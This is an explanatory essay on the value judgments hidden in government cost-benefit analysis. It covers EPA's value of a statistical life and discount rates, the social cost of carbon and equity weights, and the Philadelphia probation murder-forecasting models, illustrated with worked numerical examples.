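Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong*, stress that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not the value of a human life. EPA adds that the VSL is suitable only for small changes in risk. Paying $120 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death implies a VSL of $12m, but someone who would pay that might refuse any sum to accept certain death, and most people could not raise $12m to save themselves.

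Much of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, and economists try to isolate the part of the difference that compensates for the risk of death. This works only if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Economists also ask people in surveys what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, but respondents don't have to spend any money.

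According to Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, EPA's value of a statistical life rests on 17 wage studies and five surveys from between 1974 and 1991, and there is now enough newer research to revise it. The agency updates this figure for inflation. EPA (2024) recommends a central value of $10.7m in 2022 dollars, while the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2m for 2025.

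Much of that gap arises because the figures are for different years. For 2022, the Department of Transportation lists $12.5m, which is 17% above EPA's value. Part of the remaining gap comes from income growth, which the transport figure includes and EPA adds separately. But if officials used both numbers straight from the guidance, a rule costing $1.15bn and preventing 100 deaths would pass at the Department of Transportation and fail at EPA.

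The underlying estimates vary far more than this. *Value of Statistical Life* gives a central estimate of $8.0m, with a 90% confidence interval from $2.4m to $14.0m. The switching value for the invented rule, $10m per death, is well inside that range. Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, calls the VSL the most important economic parameter in evaluating regulation and warns of bias in how researchers choose a best estimate.

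### One price for everyone

EPA's archived page *Mortality Risk Valuation* recommends the same value "regardless of the age, income, or other population characteristic". This is a choice, because rich people usually pay more for safety than poor people do. If EPA used each group's own willingness to pay, cleaning the air over a wealthy suburb would appear to do more good than cleaning it over a poor town.

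A single value can still leave poor people worse off when they pay for the rule. Suppose the invented rule adds $100 to everyone's electricity bills, and poorer households would pay only $60 for the extra safety. Valuing that safety at the average of $120 makes the rule look worthwhile for everyone, but those households lose $40 by their own valuation. If a factory's shareholders paid instead, the same households would gain.

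EPA's BenMAP software raises the value of a statistical life (VSL) as national income grows, because richer people will pay more to reduce risk. A person in 2050 can therefore count for more than a person now. The same reasoning would support a higher VSL for richer people today, but EPA doesn't vary the VSL by individual income.

The other large choice is how to treat age. A VSL gives every death the same value, however many years the person loses. At $12m per death, each year of life is worth $2.4m if the person has five years left and $300,000 if the person has 40. NICE's method instead values each healthy year equally, so preventing a young person's death usually counts for much more than preventing an older person's.

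### The "senior death discount"

In 2003 people objected strongly to EPA's use of a lower value for the lives of older people. EPA had estimated the benefits of the Clear Skies Initiative, the Bush administration's plan to cut pollution from power plants, in two ways. One estimate used $6.1m for every death, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. The other used $3.7m for younger people and $2.3m for those over 70, figures that also appear in Center for Effective Government's *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003). EPA also applied the discount in an analysis of snowmobile emissions. Canada had already used a value 25% lower for people over 65 in 2000.

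The main estimate put the benefits of Clear Skies at $93bn, and the alternative put them at $11bn, barely twice the cost. The 37% discount for people over 70, which critics blamed, can't explain the whole drop. Even if everyone saved had been over 70, reducing the value of a life from $6.1m to $2.3m would have left about $35bn in benefits. Other changes in the assumptions must account for the rest, and they attracted much less public anger than the discount did.

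The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* attributes the lower valuations of older people's lives to John Graham, the White House official in charge of regulatory review, and describes protesters wearing stickers that advertised a senior discount. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) reports that the opposition at public hearings came mainly from older people. O'Brien's *EPA to Stop Analysis Devaluing Worth of Elderly* (2003) reports that EPA's head, Christie Whitman, announced in Baltimore on 7 May that the agency would stop the practice. The discount did not disappear entirely, and the environmental group NRDC complained in *Cheapening the Value Of Life* that a later analysis of diesel engines had moved it into a sensitivity test at the end.

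Some evidence supported a discount. *Labor Market Estimates of the Senior Discount* (2007) used wages to estimate a VSL of $6.4m for younger workers, $9.0m for those aged 35 to 44 and $3.8m for those aged 55 to 62. But these workers were all younger than the people whose lives EPA had discounted, and most people over 70 have no wage from which to estimate a VSL. The EEAC, a committee of economists that advises EPA, had examined possible adjustments to the VSL for cancer risks, and all but one member found too little theory or evidence to support most of them. *A Tale of the Tails* criticises the discounts as arbitrary and proposes valuing years of life instead when a rule changes life expectancy only slightly.

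Defenders of a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) for older people said that the public had confused economic value with moral value. The two do differ, and a lower VSL might accurately describe what older people would pay to reduce their risk of death. But the difference matters less once an agency uses the figure to decide whom to protect. If EPA could pursue only one of two equally costly rules, one preventing 100 deaths in nursing homes and the other 100 deaths in factories, the lower VSL would lead it to choose the factory rule.

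Hahn and Wallsten, who defended the discount for older people's lives, used an imaginary town with a fire chief to argue that sometimes we must choose between old and young. *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*, from the Center for Effective Government, includes the reply that a real fire chief would have enough pumps to rescue both. That reply is too optimistic about public budgets, but the example still fits air pollution badly, because people of all ages in a town breathe the same air and EPA can't protect only the young. The discount mainly affects whether a rule that protects everyone goes ahead.

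### Deaths prevented in 20 years

Cleaner air doesn't prevent every death at once, because some diseases take years to develop. Suppose the invented rule costs $1bn now, but prevents its 100 deaths in 20 years' time. At $12m per death, the result depends on the discount rate:

| When the rule prevents the deaths | Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Any | $1.2bn | Passes |
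| In 20 years | 2% | $808m | Fails |
| In 20 years | 3% | $664m | Fails |
| In 20 years | 7% | $310m | Fails |

In the 20-year case, the rule passes only if the discount rate is below about 0.9%. To pass at 7%, it would need a VSL of nearly $39m.

The example puts all the avoided deaths at the end of 20 years, which reduces the benefits more than BenMAP's default of spreading them over that period. If the rule prevented five deaths at the end of each year for 20 years, the benefits would be $893m at 3% and $636m at 7%, so the rule would still fail. EPA tells analysts to discount the money but not the number of deaths. A report could therefore correctly list 100 deaths avoided beside a benefit of $310m, and a reader who divided one by the other would get $3.1m per death instead of $12m.

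The 3% and 7% rates come from Circular A-4, guidance that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. The lower rate roughly matched the return on government bonds, and the higher one the return on private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised the circular and set a default rate of 2%. The Trump administration withdrew the revision in 2025 and restored the 2003 version. A rule that costs $1bn and prevents 130 deaths 20 years from now would have had benefits of $1.05bn under the 2023 revision, but its benefits are less than its cost at both of the restored rates.

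EPA calls the discount rate one of the most contentious issues in the economics of environmental policy, and says it uses 3% and 7% to comply with OMB's recommendations. Showing two rates has an advantage over the single official rate that the British Treasury's reviewers prefer, because an overseer can at least see that the result depends on the rate when a rule passes at 3% and fails at 7%.

### A flood wall at 3.1% and 7%

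The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) offers grants for projects such as flood defences. Applicants must use FEMA-approved tools and methods, such as a benefit-cost toolkit. According to FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a project is cost-effective if the ratio of its benefits to its costs is at least 1.0.

In 2024 FEMA cut the discount rate in its benefit-cost toolkit from 7% to 3.1%. OMB revoked the guidance behind the lower rate on 8 April 2025, and the toolkit's rate went back to 7%. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* reports that the higher rate applied to every project that had not received its award by that date. The rate was still 7% a year later, according to a webinar by the consultants Tidal Basin (2026).

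Suppose a town wants a flood wall that costs $1m and prevents $60,000 of damage a year for 50 years:

| Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Benefit-cost ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | $1.51m | 1.5 | Eligible |
| 7% | $0.83m | 0.8 | Not eligible |

The same wall on the same river would have to prevent about $72,500 of damage a year to qualify at a 7% discount rate, compared with $39,600 at 3.1%.

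FEMA said it cut the discount rate in 2024 to make it easier for states, tribes and local governments to show that their projects were cost-effective, especially for underserved communities. That aim is legitimate, but it concerns who should get help, whereas the discount rate sets how much the future matters. A low rate is also an imprecise way to pursue that aim, because it favours any project with distant benefits, including a sea wall for a rich resort. If FEMA wanted to favour poor towns, it could have accepted a lower benefit-cost ratio from them or given their losses more weight, either of which would have made the judgment visible to an overseer.

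### When EPA stopped pricing the benefits

In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced in its analysis of a gas turbine rule that it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would still estimate emissions, and would resume pricing the benefits once it had enough confidence in the modelling. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the change covers all proposals from EPA's air office.

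The agency argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected in particular to a shortcut that assigns every ton of pollution the same average benefit, even though a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. It also argued that the effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner. These concerns are fair, and the wide range of VSL estimates supports them.

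In ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026), the agency replies to critics that declining to price health benefits is not the same as placing no value on health. EPA may well be sincere, but costs still appear in dollars. For the invented rule, an overseer would see a cost of $1bn and no benefit in dollars, the same total as with a VSL of zero.

EPA's list of uncertainties includes both a scientific question (the relation between pollution and deaths) and value judgments (the value of a statistical life, or VSL, and the discount rate). If the uncertainty lay mainly in the VSL, the agency could publish the number of deaths and let others assign them a dollar value. The turbine analysis instead reports tons of pollution, so it leaves out the factual estimate of deaths as well as the value judgment.

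Nobody can tell from EPA's analysis whether that rule will save lives or lead to more deaths. The rule tightens limits for some turbines and relaxes them for large, efficient ones that run only part of the time. EPA expects operators to build between two and four of these efficient turbines every five years. Its yearly figures to 2032 add up to a net cut of 765 tons of nitrogen oxides if operators build two, and a net increase of 220 tons if they build four. EPA counts the fuel that the efficient turbines save over 30 years, but the pollution only until 2032. It concludes that the rule saves industry between $34m and $87m at a 3% discount rate.

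### The critics' case

Hubbell and Krupnick reject nearly all of EPA's reasoning. Hubbell has a stake in the argument because he led the team that developed BenMAP, but several of their points are easy to check. BenMAP already produces ranges as well as single figures. Costs are also uncertain, yet the turbine analysis reports them in dollars and discusses their uncertainty in only six lines. In 2018, a US Chamber of Commerce official quoted by The New York Times had asked for more openness about uncertainty in both costs and benefits, a more balanced request than the policy EPA adopted.

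Hubbell and Krupnick also object to treating pollution below the national air quality standard separately, a change EPA is considering. If EPA decided that such pollution did no harm, β in BenMAP's formula would be zero wherever the air met the standard, currently 9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. In a region at 8 micrograms, the invented rule would prevent no deaths instead of 100. They cite scientific reviews that found no safe threshold, though they note that EPA has acknowledged more uncertainty below 8 micrograms. They also point out that the standard depends partly on a policy decision about how much safety is adequate. Using it as the point where harm begins would turn that decision into a factual claim.

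Uncertainty matters most when it could change the decision, and often it could not. When EPA tightened the fine-particle standard in 2024, it said the change would prevent up to 4,500 deaths and yield up to $46bn in net benefits, with up to $77 of benefits for every dollar spent. If these upper figures belong together, the cost was about $600m, or roughly $135,000 per death prevented. Benefits would still have exceeded costs if EPA had overestimated the deaths tenfold and used a VSL of only $2m. A table of switching values would have addressed the complaint about false precision without removing the estimate.

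EPA's decision has a narrower practical effect than some headlines suggested. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that most Clean Air Act programmes don't allow EPA to set limits by weighing costs against health benefits. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider costs at all when it sets national air quality standards. Presidential orders require the cost-benefit analyses, but courts don't enforce those orders. So a missing benefit figure does not by itself make a rule illegal, and a rule that fails its cost-benefit analysis could still become law.

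The decision mostly changes what the public and politicians can see. In Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, Joe Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, said it cuts people off from key knowledge about the effects of reducing pollution. Outsiders can supply some of that knowledge, though an agency can ignore their figures more easily than its own. BenMAP is still free to use, and EPA published a new manual for it in the same month as the turbine rule. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780bn of harm through dirtier air.

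### Whether lives should have a price

The best argument for putting an explicit price on a life is that it makes decisions consistent. Suppose one agency requires a safety device that costs $50m for each death it prevents, while another rejects a device that would cost $2m per death prevented. Moving $100m from the first device to the second would prevent 50 deaths instead of two. Without a common price, people may not notice the discrepancy. Publishing the price also lets people argue about it, as older Americans did in 2003.

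Some advocates of regulation have long replied that money can't capture what health and nature are worth. Arnold & Porter suggest that Congress largely avoided such pricing in the Clean Air Act because society recoils from it. But any pollution limit above zero still implies an exchange rate between money and lives, since a stricter, more expensive limit would probably prevent more deaths. Attitudes toward cost-benefit analysis also seem to depend on which side the numbers favour. Under President Reagan, critics saw it as a way to block rules. More recently, progressives have cited the enormous estimated benefits of clean air, and conservatives have questioned how those benefits were calculated.

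A stronger objection is that EPA values risks people never agreed to using evidence from people who accepted risk for money. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to the risk, at least in principle, while someone who lives beside a power plant has not and usually receives nothing. Asking what the neighbour would pay for cleaner air also assumes that the plant is entitled to pollute until someone pays it to stop. If the neighbour is entitled to clean air, the better question is how much the plant would have to pay for permission to pollute. That amount would probably be higher, and some neighbours would refuse any offer.

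## Climate damage models and the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in today's money, of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does, minus any benefits. An agency multiplies it by the number of tonnes a rule would prevent and compares the result with the rule's cost. Cutting fine-particle pollution mostly helps people who live downwind, within a few decades, but a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet for centuries, so many of the people it harms live in other countries or have not been born yet. In 2020 the US government's figure was at most $7 a tonne, and by the end of 2023 EPA had adopted $190.

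### From one tonne to one price

The best-known models are DICE, PAGE and FUND. William Nordhaus first presented DICE in 1990, Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991 for European officials, and Richard Tol built FUND in the same period. Starting in 2010, a US government working group used all three for its official figures. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced them with newer models but kept the same four steps. The analyst projects population, income and emissions, converts the emissions into warming, converts the warming into damage in dollars, and discounts the damage to a present value.

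To find the effect of one tonne, the analyst runs the model twice, the second time with some extra emissions, and compares the damage in every later year. Suppose that an extra billion tonnes would make the year 2100 hotter by 0.0005°C, and that warming of T degrees costs the world 0.3% × T² of its output. If the world is already 3°C hotter by then, each further degree costs about 1.8% of output. With world output at $300 trillion, the extra damage in 2100 is

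0.0005 × 1.8% × $300 trillion = $2.7bn,

or $2.70 per tonne. Discounted over 80 years, that is worth 55 cents at 2% and about 5 cents at 5%. The analyst does the same for every other year and adds up the results.

Because the damage in this example rises with the square of the temperature, a tonne does more harm in a hotter world. That is one reason EPA's figure increases with the year of emission, from $190 for 2020 to $310 for 2050. Another is that people will probably be richer by then and willing to pay more to avoid damage.

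The total also depends on what the model leaves out. EPA's estimate omits ocean acidification and most of the damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, and the agency acknowledges that this implicitly values them at zero. Nordhaus's model adds 25% for missing damage, while EPA adds nothing. One study that EPA cites found that including eight tipping points, such as thawing permafrost, would raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%.

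### The Ramsey formula

Most of these models get their discount rate from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

This is the British Treasury's formula without the allowance for catastrophe, and with η in place of μ. Growth in consumption per person (g) is a forecast, and pure time preference (δ) is an ethical choice. η, which measures how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer, depends on both evidence and values. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to a person with twice the income, and if η is 2, it matters a quarter as much.

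In 2006 Nicholas Stern, a British economist, published a review for his government that called for large and early cuts in emissions. Nordhaus objected that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. The table shows what each man's settings do to $1 trillion of damage that occurs in 100 years:

| Settings | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249bn |
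| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7bn |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18bn |
| Nordhaus with Stern's η | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | $32bn |
| Nordhaus with Stern's g | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18bn |

Stern's settings make the same damage count about 53 times as much as Nordhaus's do, and no single term explains the gap. Replacing Nordhaus's growth forecast with Stern's lowers the discount rate as much as replacing his δ, because his η of 2 doubles the difference between the two forecasts. An overseer who sees only a discount rate of 5.5% therefore can't tell how much of it reflects a preference for people alive now and how much reflects optimism about the economy.

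A high η gives more priority to poor people over rich ones, so it implies less indifference to future generations than it may seem to. It reduces the weight on future damage only because the model projects that later generations will be richer. At 2% growth, people in 100 years would have about seven times today's income. If growth turns negative, the same term increases the weight on future damage, and EPA's simulations include some years in which the discount rate falls below zero.

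### Markets or ethics

Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns people earn on investments. On this view, a government that spends money on the climate gives up other investments it could have left to later generations. If $100bn earned 5.5% a year for a century, it would grow to about $21 trillion. Spending it instead to prevent $1 trillion of damage would leave later generations much worse off. Supporters also see no reason for economists to replace the preferences people show in their choices with a philosopher's.

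Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person born in 2100 matters as much as one born today, so the only good reason for a positive δ is that humanity might not survive to suffer the damage. His δ of 0.1% a year therefore reflects a forecast of extinction risk, with no preference for the present, and implies about a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century. Ramsey himself called discounting later people's wellbeing "ethically indefensible".

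Nobody has set up the $100bn fund, so the people who suffer from a hotter climate may never receive its returns. Market rates show how living people trade off their own money over a few decades, but the people most affected by the climate in 2150 can't take part in those markets. EPA notes that no nearly riskless asset lasts as long as the damage.

Stern's critics argue that a very low δ with an η of 1 would require absurd sacrifices. In a simple textbook economy where investment always earns 4%, a planner using his values would save 97.5% of national income. Technical progress weakens this objection because it makes later people richer without such saving. But the problem remains that Stern asks people today to give up a lot for descendants he expects to be richer.

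The practical gap has narrowed, mainly because interest rates fell. EPA follows the market approach but uses returns on US government bonds, which averaged between 1.5% and 2% after inflation from 1991 to 2020. Its central near-term rate is 2%, with a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24, so a method like Nordhaus's now produces a δ close to Stern's. In a survey that EPA cites, economists who had published on discounting gave a median rate of 2%, and their most common answer for δ was zero. Using company profits instead of government bonds would still give a much higher rate. The choice between them is partly factual, because it depends on whether climate damage would be worst when the economy is doing well or badly.

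### Harm beyond the border

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and most of that damage occurs outside the United States. US officials must therefore decide whether to count harm to people in other countries. The usual argument for leaving it out is that a government answers to its own citizens, who also pay much of the cost of its rules. Circular A-4, the 2003 White House guidance, tells agencies to focus on citizens and residents and to report international effects separately.

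EPA justifies counting worldwide harm mostly by appealing to American interests. For example, floods in Thailand in 2011 cost one US hard drive maker $199m, and about nine million Americans live abroad. The models capture few of the ways that damage abroad harms Americans, so counting only the damage within US borders probably understates the harm to them.

The more important argument for counting harm abroad is that all countries can be better off if each one does it. Suppose there are ten identical countries, each tonne of emissions does $10 of damage in every one of them, and cutting a tonne costs $40. A country that counts only harm to itself won't cut emissions. But if each country cuts one tonne, each pays $40 and avoids $100 of damage. The United States produces about 12% of the world's emissions, so if every government counted only domestic harm, none would count the damage that the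 other 88% does to Americans.

This argument works only if American cuts lead other countries to cut too, because a country that acts alone still pays $40 to save itself $10. EPA cites research suggesting that carbon pricing in one country makes it more likely elsewhere. It also cites the economist Matthew Kotchen's estimate that the United States would benefit most if every country used a figure nearly 75% as high as the worldwide one. These are factual claims that better evidence could show to be wrong. An analyst who defends the worldwide figure only as self-interest avoids the value judgment about whether the flooding of a farm in Bangladesh matters even when no American gains from preventing it.

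US agencies are also inconsistent about whose losses they count. They normally include the full cost of complying with a rule, even when foreign shareholders bear part of it. If they count foreigners' lost profits, it is hard to defend excluding foreigners' deaths on the ground that a government serves its own citizens.

### The price of a death in a poor country

An analyst who counts harm to foreigners has to decide how much weight to give it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, faced this problem in 1995. In one chapter, David Pearce, an economist at University College London, and his colleagues valued deaths by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that this method valued a life at $1.5m in the richest countries and $100,000 in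 poorer ones.

At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the work. India's environment minister had already called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". Critics also worried about the effect on policy, because the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at only 1.5% to 2% of the world economy, and some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) cites calculations that valued all lives equally, added other missing factors, and put the damage at up to a quarter of the world's wealth each year.

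David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. He told Times Higher Education that the chapter simply reported that people value risks differently, partly because of their incomes, and that valuing everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". He also said that averaging the values would not change the study's conclusions much.

Whether he was right about that depends on the average. Suppose climate change kills 100 people in a rich country and 900 in a poor one with the same population:

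| Value per death | Total damage | Poor country's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5m and $100,000 | $240m | 38% |
| $240,000 for everyone (average across deaths) | $240m | 90% |
| $800,000 for everyone (average across both populations) | $800m | 90% |
| $1.5m for everyone | $1.5bn | 90% |

Averaging the value of a life across deaths leaves the total cost unchanged by definition, but averaging it across everyone alive raises the total, because more of the deaths are in the poor country. In a 2022 study that EPA cites, Carleton and colleagues estimated the cost of climate-related deaths at $15 to $65 per tonne with values based on income, and at $46 to $144 with a single global average.

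The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* eventually stated that there was "no consensus" on how to value statistical lives, and that using the rich countries' value everywhere would increase the estimated damage several times. In 2001 the panel went further. According to IPCC (2007), it advised using uniform global weights "in order to treat all human beings as equal".

EPA's 2023 estimate varies the value of a death with national income. It uses about $10m for an American in 2020 and proportionally less elsewhere, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for about $1m. Deaths make up roughly half to three-quarters of total damage in the two EPA models that list damage by type, so this choice greatly affects the estimate. Within the United States, by contrast, EPA values the deaths of rich and poor people equally.

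EPA's science advisers warn that valuing poor people's safety more highly than they do themselves could lead to decisions that leave them worse off. This risk is real when poor people pay for the extra safety, as they do through their electricity bills in the air pollution example. It is much smaller when American power companies and their customers pay to reduce emissions, because villagers in a poor country get the protection without paying for it.

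### Equity weights

An analyst can keep the income-based values and correct for poverty afterwards with an equity weight, a multiplier that makes a dollar lost by a poor person count for more. A common version is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

where η is the same term as in the Ramsey formula. If someone has a tenth of the reference income and η is 1, the weight is 10. With American income as the reference, a death valued at $1m then counts as $10m, the same as an American's. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* makes a similar point in reverse: using one average value for everyone amounts to applying weights with an η of 1.

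EPA's η of 1.24 would give a weight of about 17, so the poorer person's death would count for $17m and the American's for $10m. Someone who wants every death to count equally should therefore set one value for all deaths and use equity weights only for losses of money. At an η of 1, both deaths would count as $1m if the analyst instead used the poorer country's income as the reference. To compare weighted damage with an unweighted cost, the analyst should use the income of the people who pay that cost as the reference.

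EPA does not use equity weights in its estimates. It argues that cost-benefit analysis tests whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers, and that separate reports can show who gains and loses. Keeping total costs and benefits separate from their distribution has some merit, because weights would bring a disputed view about inequality into every total. But the IPCC's 1995 summary points out that the separation is valid only if institutions exist that can redistribute the costs, and no institution compensates most victims of climate change. EPA also already uses η to discount damage to later generations because they will be richer, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to differences in income among people alive now.

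### Why the official figure changed

The US government began pricing carbon regularly after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule in 2008. The court accepted that estimates varied, but found that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) gives the main figures since 2017:

| Period | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Harm counted |
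|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020, first Trump administration | $1 to $7 | 7% to 3% | Within the US |
| From 2021, Biden administration | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| From late 2023, EPA | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |

The $51 figure was the Obama administration's estimate, adjusted for inflation. The first Trump administration kept the same models and changed only two inputs. Leaving out damage abroad accounts for most of the difference between $51 and $7, since both figures use a 3% discount rate. Raising the rate to 7% then reduced the estimate from $7 to $1. A rule that cut emissions at a cost of $40 per tonne would have passed a cost-benefit test under Obama and failed it under Trump.

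The rise to $190 reflects both new science and a lower discount rate. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) criticizes EPA for not showing how much each contributed. The criticism is fair, especially because EPA had also cut its forecast of future emissions by more than two-thirds, which should make each tonne less harmful.

Both sets of estimates include a 2.5% discount rate, which allows a rough breakdown of the $139 increase. At that rate, the earlier models gave $76 and EPA's newer ones give $120, so about $44 of the increase came from changes other than the headline rate, such as better estimates of deaths from heat. The remaining $95, about two-thirds, came from lowering the rate from 3% to 2%. This probably understates the role of discounting, because EPA's newer rates decline over time while the older ones stayed constant.

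The discount rate changes EPA's estimates more than the choice of damage model does. At 2%, its three damage models give $190, $190 and $200 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The average across the models is $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. The close agreement between the models may be partly luck, since they measure different kinds of damage and each has a wide uncertainty range.

### No official figure

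On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires and to count only domestic effects unless a law requires more. Under the guidance, agencies that must estimate tonnes of emissions should still not put a dollar value on the harm. If an appeals court requires a dollar value, they should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to treat the ruling as binding in other cases.

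Clark, then the White House's acting head of regulatory review, argued that highly uncertain dollar figures would mislead the public. EPA later made a similar argument about air pollution. Here too, an agency could report the switching value instead. For the rule that costs $40 per tonne, an overseer would only need to judge whether a tonne does more than $40 of harm, without choosing between $51 and $190.

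The administration has also started to repeal the rules that relied on the figure. In September 2026 EPA revoked the limits on greenhouse gases from power plants (Gross, 2026, *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant*). Sources told CBS News that the decision could prevent future administrations from restoring such limits (*EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants*, 2026). In late October the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher, 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). EPA had introduced the $190 estimate in its analysis of the methane rule.

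## Risk scores for offenders, families and patients

Unlike the social cost of carbon, which adds up small harms to billions of people, a risk score concerns one person at a time. Officials use it to choose whom to supervise, investigate or treat when they can't do so for everybody. Whoever builds a risk score has to decide which event to predict, how far ahead to look and how many false alarms to accept. These value judgments can be easy to miss because most risk scores contain no prices.

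### Ten false alarms for each missed murder

In 2005 Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the roughly 50,000 offenders it supervised would commit murder. Its officers typically had 150 to 200 cases each and saw most offenders once a month, so the department wanted to concentrate on the most dangerous. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes a model that predicted whether prosecutors would charge an offender with murder or attempted murder within two years.

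Prosecutors had charged only 322 of the 30,000 people whose records the researchers used to build the model. Predicting that nobody would be charged would have been right about 99% of the time, but useless. The researchers therefore asked officials how much worse it was to miss a future murderer than to flag someone who would not kill. When pressed for a number, the officials roughly agreed that it was ten times worse. They saw little harm in a false alarm, because it mainly led to extra supervision and services that might help the person anyway.

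The ratio entered the calculation through the choice of past cases. The model was a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether they are under 23, and then votes on the outcome. It learns from its own random sample of past cases, and the researchers controlled how many of the people in each sample had faced a murder charge. Trees predict murder more readily when such people make up a larger share of the sample than they do of the real population. The researchers adjusted the mix by trial and error until false alarms outnumbered missed cases by about ten to one:

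| Method | Future murder charges caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 322 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical method | 1 | 321 | 1 |
| Random forest | 137 | 185 | 1,764 |

As the officials had asked, the forest made about six times as many errors as flagging nobody would have. Berk and colleagues say it outperformed logistic regression mostly because it can capture irregular patterns, such as a risk that falls steeply until age 30 and then levels off. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a lower threshold would have let the regression flag more people too.

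A ratio of error counts is also different from a ratio of harms. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the forest's errors are as bad as 1,764 + (10 × 185) = 3,614 false alarms, while flagging nobody is as bad as 10 × 322 = 3,220. By the officials' stated ratio, the department would have done slightly better without the forecasts. Flagging this group makes sense only if a missed case is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm (1,764 / 137), and then only if the extra supervision prevents every murder. If it prevents one in five, the ratio has to be at least 64.

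The officials might well have accepted 64, because they considered false alarms almost harmless. But an overseer who heard "ten to one" would probably not have realised what the department was committing to by using the forecasts. Berk and colleagues report that varying the ratio between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 changed the results too little for anyone to object, and that nobody yet knew whether the extra services would prevent murders. Some of the people flagged committed new crimes before the department could help them.

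The harm of a false alarm depends on what officials do with the flag. In Philadelphia, a flag made people eligible for a special unit where each officer had fewer than 20 cases and could offer therapy and job training. Judges then asked for the same forecasts to help them decide on bail, where a false alarm could mean months in jail. A ratio chosen for offering extra services does not justify jailing people at the same threshold. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that many people would find the number of false alarms far too high for any punishment or added restraint. They also point out that judges already make informal forecasts, whose errors nobody counts. This is a good reason to test a model against judges' own predictions, though the two could be equally accurate and still make different errors.

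### A ratio fitted to the number of officers

From 2009 the department used a broader model on every new case. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) explains that the model classed people as high risk if it predicted that they would be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. Officials again asked for a ratio of ten to one. The model flagged far more people than the department could supervise closely, so the researchers lowered the ratio until the high-risk group was about 15% of cases, the most that officials thought their staff could handle.

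The version introduced in November 2011 produced 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 missed cases. Barnes and Hyatt conclude that the department "deemed" a missed case about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. But the officials had too few officers to act on their original view. They had not decided that violent crime was only a quarter as bad as they first thought. A city council would be misled if it read 2.6 as the department's opinion. It would learn more from an estimate of how many extra serious offenders the model could flag if the council paid for more staff.

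The 15% cap also constrained the definition of high risk. If the researchers had included burglary, or looked five years ahead instead of two, too many people would have qualified. Over time, officials found that they could manage a larger group, partly because nearly half of the high-risk offenders were in jail on any given day. Barnes and Hyatt compared the three versions of the model on cases from 2001 that the researchers had not used to build any of them:

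| | 2009 version | 2010 version | 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged as high risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
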